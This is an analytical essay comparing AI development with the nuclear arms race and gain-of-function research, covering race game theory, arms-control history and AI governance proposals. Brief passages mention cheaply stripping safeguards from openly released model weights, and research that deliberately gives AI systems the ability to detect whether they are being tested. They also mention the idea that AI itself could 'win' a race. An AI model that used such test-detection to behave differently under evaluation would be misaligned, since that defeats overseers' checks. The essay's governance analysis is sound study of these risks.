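# AI development compared with the nuclear arms race and with gain-of-function research

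## What the two comparisons claim, and how to test a historical analogy

Debates over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) draw on two earlier cases in which people tried to restrain a dangerous technology. One is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, with its treaties and inspections. The other is gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Its history includes official reviews, voluntary pauses and an unresolved dispute over whether a laboratory accident caused COVID-19. Both cases bear on whether governments and researchers can hold back when doing so means giving something up, and whether anyone can check that they have.

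### Who makes the comparisons

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Elon Musk went further and said that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Both statements compare the size of the dangers, and neither implies anything about how to control AI.

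In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. The AI version would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power. The three cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies for which reacting to harm was not enough.

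Altman seems to have kept to this view. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of that report from October 2026, adds that he favoured an IAEA-like body over merging the leading laboratories or letting one company disable its rivals' chips. The next month he and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work) may surpass human ability. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

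Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, chooses his comparison to suit the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he prefers to compare AI with cars, airplanes and drugs when discussing regulation at the current stage, and he wants an agency modelled on the one that certifies aircraft. He says the strongest systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and call for harsher measures. He already uses the nuclear comparison for relations between states. The Irish Times (2026) reports that he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. These positions are compatible, because one concerns what a product may do to the public and the other what a rival state may gain. But they show that "AI is like nuclear weapons" means little unless the writer says which problem is being compared. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on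 the Next Generation of AI*, uses the term "AI arms control" for what Anthropic is now urging on its competitors.

Fewer people compare AI to gain-of-function research, and they mean two different things by it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) applies the term to the whole industry. Its columnist sees in AI developers the same appetite for pushing limits without restraint that he sees in the virologists. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* applies it only to research that gives a system an ability "no sane person" would want it to have, such as knowing whether it is being tested or in real use. The poster is torn, because building such abilities on purpose looks reckless, but without them researchers may have no way to find out whether their detection tools and safeguards work. One reply observes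 that biologists restrict only certain functions, so AI researchers would first have to decide which abilities count as dangerous, and it suggests finding unknown software flaws as a candidate. Another reply uses the term so broadly that it excludes nothing, holding that all technology is gain-of-function research "on matter".

### Fissile material, pathogens and model weights

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Weapon builders use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material, because both sustain the reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, and a weapon typically needs around 90 per cent, so engineers spin uranium gas through centrifuges to raise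 the share. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel. Few states have had the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium on an industrial scale, and nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, even with a perfect design.

Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and much of it is routine laboratory work. The dispute concerns experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Virologists do them to learn what nature might produce next. Influenza B, for example, infects humans and harbour seals. If a researcher introduced a mutation that let it infect rabbits, the result would help show which part of the genome determines the host, and so where a drug might block infection. The best-known case involved the bird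 flu virus H5N1. According to The Conversation's *Gain of function research is more than just tweaking risky viruses*, experimenters showed that the virus could pass through the air between ferrets a few feet apart, and identified several changes it would need before it could spread among mammals. Surveillance teams now know to look for those changes. The objection is that the experimenter has made a more dangerous virus to study the danger, and has to rely on containment rules, graded by biosafety level, to keep it in the laboratory.

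A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, begins as an enormous set of nearly random numbers called weights. In the main stage of training, the developer's computers feed text through the model, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words, which occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour. Engineers call the computing work "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The finished weights are stored as a file, so anyone who obtains them can copy them like any other file and run the model on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it. Klyman and Piliero note that a developer can do very little to stop a model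 from spreading after releasing it openly, and that outsiders can cheaply remove its built-in safeguards by training it a little further.

Most of the cost of a model therefore goes into the first copy, whereas each additional bomb needs its own fissile material. In this one respect, model weights are more like a virus than fissile material, because a competent laboratory can grow a virus from a tiny sample.

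### Four questions for a historical analogy

We argue from analogy when we infer that a new case will have the same result as a known case because the two share some feature. The inference is good only if that feature produced the result in the known case, so counting resemblances is of little use. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between nuclear weapons and AI and ten ways in which AI is unique. The equal totals don't show whether the analogy holds, because most of the entries have no bearing on any given conclusion.

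Four questions do more to separate sound comparisons from weak ones:

1. Which feature of the old case produced the result?
2. Does AI have that feature?
3. Is the historical claim itself true?
4. Would another case give the opposite lesson?

The lesson of a historical event depends on why it happened. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two explanations for the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues hold that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe cite growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If the first explanation is right, a fairer offer might succeed with AI, but if hostility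 between the powers would have led to the rejection of any offer, a better-drafted one will not help.

People also tend to accept the history without checking it. The Washington Examiner columnist writes of a "pandemic-causing tech disaster" as though investigators had established that research caused COVID-19, but they have not. A warning about careless research may still be right, but it needs an undisputed example.

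Matthijs Maas has catalogued 55 analogies for AI, including fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. With so many available, an advocate can find a precedent for almost any policy, so a rival analogy is useful when it shares the feature at issue but turned out differently. Even then, the evidence is thin. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history is a sample of one, and Toby Ord's that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the 1940s without the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

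A common argument shows how to use the questions together. Its premises are that control of fissile material, which is scarce and traceable, has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and that advanced AI also depends on scarce physical inputs. Its conclusion is that governments can limit the spread of advanced AI by controlling those inputs.

On this account, nuclear material could be controlled because no weapon can be built without it, few plants can make it, and inspectors can find and count it. AI shares some of these features. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a newcomer with copied weights can skip the training run. Sastry and colleagues,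 whose work on governing compute Hatz reviews, acknowledge both limits. They apply the logic of controlling inputs to AI without claiming that chips and uranium are alike.

The historical premise also needs qualifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear devices after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, so the controls at best slowed the spread. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. Control of material may have worked largely because the strongest states agreed on it. Biology is a contrary case, because a small sample of a pathogen can be enough to start from, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned biological weapons since 1975 without any inspectorate. Uranium is the closer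 guide if dangerous AI continues to depend on large stocks of chips, while pathogens are closer if it can spread through copied weights. Which of these holds depends on the chip supply, the cost of training and the security of weights.

### What scholars have drawn from nuclear history

To map how scholars use the nuclear precedent, Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked the reference lists of what she found. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

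Hatz sorts the studies by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret. Others cover security and strategy, including whether states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the most common model and verification as the recurring concern. The most recent group covers domestic safety regulation and draws on the nuclear power rule that an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level. The literature has also shifted its focus from the 1940s to the later decades of treaties and inspections, and Hatz suspects that the most apt comparison may change faster than scholars can publish.

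Her central finding is that the analogy has uses that do not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other by threatening AI infrastructure. The analogy also supplies warnings, such as the fate of the Baruch Plan, and widens the range of policies people will discuss. Because statesmen once seriously considered handing nuclear technology to an international body, a similar proposal for computing power is harder to dismiss as fantasy.

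This is persuasive for concepts, since a borrowed term can help an analyst state exactly where two situations differ. It is persuasive for only some warnings. The argument that IAEA-style inspections will fail for software depends on a difference between the two domains, as Hatz says. The argument that an unfair offer will fail again depends on the same cause being at work in both, so the four questions apply in full. Bold precedents show only that serious people once considered an idea. The most ambitious nuclear proposals failed, so their feasibility is as doubtful as before. A search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will also mostly find authors who think it has lessons, so the review is better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of whether they are right to use it.

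### The case that the comparisons mislead

Some critics think the nuclear comparison does harm. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls equating AI with nuclear war a "misleadingly simple analogy" and says it invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, which involves an uncertain chain of failures across global systems. This criticism applies to the image of sudden annihilation, but it has less force against someone who cites the IAEA only to ask how inspections work.

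Klyman and Piliero criticize the policy lessons drawn from the nuclear comparison. They argue that nuclear diplomacy could rely on a fairly firm line between civilian and military activity. The United States has used that line in energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, whose governments receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no such line, they say, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Governments also do not hold the technology, and in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast somewhat, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and keeping the two uses separate takes promises and inspections. But inspectors can measure how enriched a plant's uranium is, while no equivalent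 measurement of a general-purpose model separates peaceful from harmful use.

They conclude that governments should put most of their effort into rules of behaviour. Their precedents include the 2015 pledge in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced cyber operations to steal intellectual property, and the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how ships behaved near one another but not the ships themselves. They still keep some ideas from nuclear arms control. They accept that states can restrict access to chips, and they want Washington and Beijing to share safety technology, as American officials once shared with the Soviets the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. For an AI system capable of a massive cyberattack, they suggest standards like those for gain-of-function research on lethal pathogens.

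## Is AI development an arms race?

Agreements on behaviour achieve little if the parties are determined to get ahead of each other, so it matters whether AI developers and their governments are in an arms race. People usually mean by this that each side has to build because the other is building. Nuclear history includes a well-studied example of that pressure, and two cases in which the builders were wrong about what their rival was doing.

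### How the security dilemma filled the arsenals

A state that arms itself to become safer can leave both itself and its rival less safe. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978. It can arise even when neither state wants to attack. Suppose one state buys missiles as a deterrent. Its rival can't be sure of that intention, and the same missiles could be used to attack, so the rival prepares for an attack by buying more of its own. The first state then takes that purchase as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought the dilemma was most severe when attack was easier than defence and when nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

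Early nuclear missiles met both conditions. Each side feared a first strike that would destroy its bombers and missiles on the ground, so it wanted enough weapons for some to survive. Every weapon it added gave the other side one more target to aim at. In September 1961, American intelligence analysts expected Soviet plans to depend increasingly on American ones, including the number of hardened missile sites the United States built (US State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

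The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated). At the start of 2026, nine countries held about 12,187, and the United States and Russia owned 86 per cent of them. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that about 9,745 warheads are available for military use, roughly 130 more than a year before.

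### Two races that began with a mistake

Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. After German scientists became the first to split a heavy nucleus, he feared that Hitler would get the bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. According to the essay *Are you really in a race?*, the German leadership decided against a crash programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. Its advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the labour and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project went ahead and in its peak year took 0.4 per cent of American economic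 output.

The Germans also misjudged who was ahead. After the war the British held ten German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how these men believed they were far ahead of the Allies until the news of Hiroshima arrived. So scientists on both sides thought Germany was leading when it had no serious bomb programme.

The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb, which had started it, was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the work at Los Alamos to deter a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.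 The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist who left for moral reasons. He later collected explanations from scientists who had shared his motive but stayed. The most common reason was that they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

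The second mistake concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence agencies then judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. A CIA history (1975) traces the start of the "missile gap" controversy to that judgement.

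By August 1960 the agencies still had not positively identified any operational launch sites outside the test range. They based their estimates on assumptions about Soviet strategy and industry, and the estimates differed widely. The US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* records three projections for mid-1963. The Army and Navy thought 200 launchers most likely, the Director of Central Intelligence 400, and the Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were ignoring the failure to find launch sites after years of searching, which he considered evidence about how many there were.

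New intelligence settled most of the argument a year later. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, though the Air Force held out for about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the true number as four, against about forty American missiles. The Soviet Union also had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. But intelligence analysts now concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to field only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the earlier overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

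The United States went on to deploy more than a thousand ICBMs by the late 1960s, even though it had found out that the Soviet Union had not been racing. It had also continued its atomic bomb programme after learning the same about Germany.

*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the first mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the second brought the ICBM build-up forward by about five years. These are guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and in the essay's cases the fear proved wrong. It also mentions the opposite error, when American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb and the Soviets tested one in 1949. So the record shows governments committing themselves before they knew what the rival was doing, but not that races are usually imaginary. The essay warns that well-meaning experts may do the same with AI because of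 an "AGI gap", a belief that China may be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

### A game with four outcomes

Suppose both sides can build the technology. Whether they should race depends on what they stand to lose by racing, which a simple game can make precise. Each of two sides either races or holds back, without knowing what the other will choose. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 5. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by 100. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if one side races and *q* if both do. The numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning works with other numbers.

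Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe if one side races, and *q* is the probability if both do. If the rival holds back, racing yields 10 − 100*p* on average and holding back yields 6, so racing is better only if *p* is below 4 per cent. If the rival races, racing yields 5 − 100*q* on average and holding back yields −100*p*, because a catastrophe harms both sides. Racing is then better only if *q* exceeds *p* by less than 5 percentage points. Four pairs of probabilities give four different games, but both sides get 6 in each game if both hold back.

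| *p* | *q* | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8 | −2 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | −5 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 2% | 10% | 8 | −2 | −5 | Chicken |
| 5% | 12% | 5 | −5 | −7 | Holding back is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both held back. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs penalties.

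In the assurance game, each side holds back if it is sure the other will too (for a payoff of 6 rather than 5) and races if it expects the other to race (0 rather than −5). Neither gains by breaking an agreement the other keeps, so each needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each side wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather give way than have both race (a payoff of −2 rather than −5). Each is therefore tempted to commit to racing first and publicly, so that its rival has to back down, which is dangerous because both may commit.

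If *p* is 5 per cent and *q* is 12 per cent, each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, so no treaty is necessary. The 12 per cent figure is based on the assumption that competition itself makes the work more dangerous, since two independent attempts with a 5 per cent risk each would give a combined risk of only 9.75 per cent.

The four games have the same prizes but differ in how likely each side thinks it is that the technology will destroy its own builder. One side's confidence that it won't can lead both to race. If one government believes the first row of the table and its rival believes the second, the first will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will race too, though it would have held back if the first had.

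This risk was close to zero for the bomb. A state that built one faced danger from the other side's weapons and from accidents in a later crisis, but building it did not threaten to destroy the state. The exception was the fear, raised by Edward Teller in 1942, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Other physicists found flaws in his calculation and went ahead, though some worry remained until the first test in 1945. With *p* and *q* near zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the nuclear race is a poor guide to what governments would do if they believed that building advanced AI could kill their own citizens, though a much better one if they didn't.

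Commentators often miss this dependence on beliefs. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares AI rivals first to prisoners and then to drivers playing chicken. Players can't choose which game they are in, but he suggests that the United States and China switch to a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. The two countries would be in a stag hunt if both came to think that racing alone was too dangerous to be worth the prize, or if something else changed the payoffs.

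### When safety work makes a race more dangerous

The game above has a single move, but real competitors learn as they go, and one is usually ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models both features. Two states compete to be the first to put a new technology to decisive use. Each has a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, and can see the other's. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. At the end of the period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

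A more powerful version is more likely to win. A version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below, which the state understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, or how much each state would mind the other's victory. It is between 0 and 1, so both states would always rather lose than suffer a disaster.

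In the model, surprisingly, a safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, one state is a level ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version available has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the lagging state can wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the lagging state catches up, both use only the weaker, safer version.

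Now suppose that engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent. If the example's other values stay the same and the states settle on the safest behaviour that suits them both, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent. It rises because both states start to use a version that they previously left alone, an effect economists call risk compensation.

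Once both states are deploying the most powerful version of a technology anyway, every further safety improvement lowers the overall risk, and states with more enmity reach that point sooner. Safety work is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who were still being careful. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had avoided for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement might persuade those militaries that the weapons were safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety result until it is good enough to make a large difference.

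The model's second result is that the risk depends on both how close the rivals are and how much enmity there is between them, which is more conditional than Hatz's summary of it as a warning about closely matched competitors. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up, and the race is fairly safe. The danger grows as the laggard closes the gap, because it can now win by cutting corners. If enmity is high, the risk peaks when the laggard is close enough to gamble but still behind, then falls once it catches up and can compete with a version it understands. A tie is more dangerous when enmity is moderate, because the laggard then waits until it has caught up before gambling. More enmity never lowers the risk in the model, so reducing enmity is the safest policy. Helping one side to catch up or pull ahead could raise or lower the risk.

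People behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The participants did not answer to a legislature or a general staff, so the result supports the model's assumptions about psychology more than its forecasts about states.

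The model also assumes that each side knows how far the other has got, which was not true in 1942 or 1957. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

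### Is "arms race" the right name?

Most scholars who have considered the question do not think AI development is an arms race, according to Hatz. Matthijs Maas argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while an arms race is a competition in particular weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that military spending grows abnormally fast in an arms race, and that spending on military AI is growing nowhere near that fast. He considers the competition an ordinary security dilemma. These scholars still accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could develop within the wider competition.

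A state's first nuclear bomb changes its strategic position at once, whereas AI's strategic value rises continuously, as *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) points out. Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning implies that this should make the competition less dangerous. But the argument fails if the competitors believe that superintelligence would give whoever gets it first a permanent advantage, because a small lead could then decide the outcome.

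Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected to the term for another reason in a 2023 essay for *Time*. She argued that one side can win an arms race, but the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under the whole crowd. In terms of the game, Grace thinks *p* is high.

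Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were more concerned with the effects of the language. They warned in a 2018 paper that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, whether or not a race existed. The game shows how this could happen. If politicians persuade a country that losing would be a calamity, worth −50 instead of 0, the third row of the table changes from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, because giving way to a racing rival is now worth −52 and racing is worth −5. In the fourth row, where holding back was always best, each side now races if it expects the other to. The technology is as dangerous as before in both rows, but the fear of losing now outweighs the fear of catastrophe.

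Supporters of racing reply that the fear is justified. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes their view, traces it to an old idea in the study of war, that a much stronger state keeps the peace because it has no need to fight and weaker states would be foolish to fight it. On this view, a country that slows down for safety checks makes itself vulnerable. But the idea concerns what happens after one side has won a clear lead, and leaves open how much danger a government should accept to gain that lead and whether it will last.

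Another, more practical reply is that leaders are behaving as if they were in a race, whatever scholars call it. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". In 2022 the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China and subsidised chip factories at home, on condition that the recipients did not build the most advanced kind in China. The Chinese state has invested heavily in its own chip industry. Kluth believes that Beijing can't ease off while it is slightly behind.

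The evidence that the United States is racing is stronger than the evidence that China is. American officials say openly that they are racing. China's spending on chips fits a race, but it also fits a country that wants to stop depending on a hostile supplier. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", argues that there is little sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence. American officials' belief in a race is good evidence of what the United States will do, but the missile gap, a Soviet lead that American officials believed in and that did not exist, is a reason not to treat their belief as evidence about China.

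### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (both quoted in Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). His department wrote in a post, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (reproduced in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

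Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually harm millions. But the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful capability to the public. She thinks the American government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme to reach it sooner would leave less of both.

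The Manhattan Project had advantages that an AI version would lack. It had a single customer and a definite end point, a working bomb. The government controlled the work from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. For that reason, Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, considers a government monopoly unattainable.

Racing might still be worth the danger if the winner could use its lead to slow down and make the technology safe. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating and doubt that the winner would have such a lead, because no project can keep its secrets perfectly. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, reached a similar conclusion from the wartime record. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, leaving very little time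 for safety research. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a four-year lead. Soviet spies had taken so much information from the project that the Soviet Union could test its own bomb in August 1949.

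## Why nuclear rivals accepted limits, and whether AI rivals would

In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its nuclear monopoly. The offer failed, and the Soviet Union ended the monopoly with its own test in 1949. Apart from a 1959 treaty that kept Antarctica free of weapons, the two countries did not agree on any limit until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Within another decade the Soviet Union had caught up. Whether AI rivals would accept limits depends partly on whether they need to go through something similar first.

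### The offer of 1946

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. If countries owned uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to guess what the owners meant to do with them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous facility. Inspectors could then treat any such plant run by a country as a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its soil would gain only a limited head start.

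Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and settle the controls afterwards.

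The order mattered because each version would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs with no means of checking that the Soviets were not building any. Hatz reports two explanations for the failure, an unfair offer and a wider hostility. The timing supports the second, because Stalin ordered a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, ten months before he saw Baruch's terms. He might still have given up the programme for a better offer, but nothing he did suggests that he would have.

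The same difficulty would arise today if Washington offered to halt its most advanced AI work once inspectors were in place in Chinese data centres. Beijing would have to give up secrecy first, in return for a promise.

### A near miss, a hotline and a test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments tried to resolve the crisis with no fast way to communicate. A long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. Khrushchev announced his final acceptance over Radio Moscow because a diplomatic cable would have been too slow.

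In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals, because written messages left less room for misunderstanding than speech. It was working by the end of August. That summer they also signed, with Britain, a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but could not agree on how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory. So they banned the tests that each could detect from outside the other's borders and went on testing underground.

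Neither agreement required either government to trust the other very much or accept a worse military position. The hotline did not limit weapons, and the test ban allowed both sides to keep improving theirs. But the ban stopped most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public in many countries, and both governments hoped it would make it harder for other countries to develop a first bomb.

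### The bargain between those with the bomb and those without

The two superpowers also both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States did not want its allies to start nuclear wars of their own, and the Soviet Union was particularly anxious that West Germany should not get the bomb. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, turned this shared interest into a bargain. It recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the IAEA. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that have it, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

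This bargain is plainly unequal, and states without the bomb have complained ever since that the nuclear powers are slow to keep their side of it. Most of them signed anyway. A country that did not want a bomb, or could not afford one, gained more from its neighbours' promise not to have one than it lost by making the same promise. Many also had the protection of a superpower. The bargain therefore worked best on states whose security did not depend on having their own bomb.

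### Mutual assured destruction and the treaties between equals

The superpowers' own arsenals were harder to limit. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had matched the United States in long-range missiles, and the two lived under mutual assured destruction. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that whoever attacked could expect the victim to strike back and destroy it. By the late 1960s American planners had defined the capacity to retaliate as the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack.

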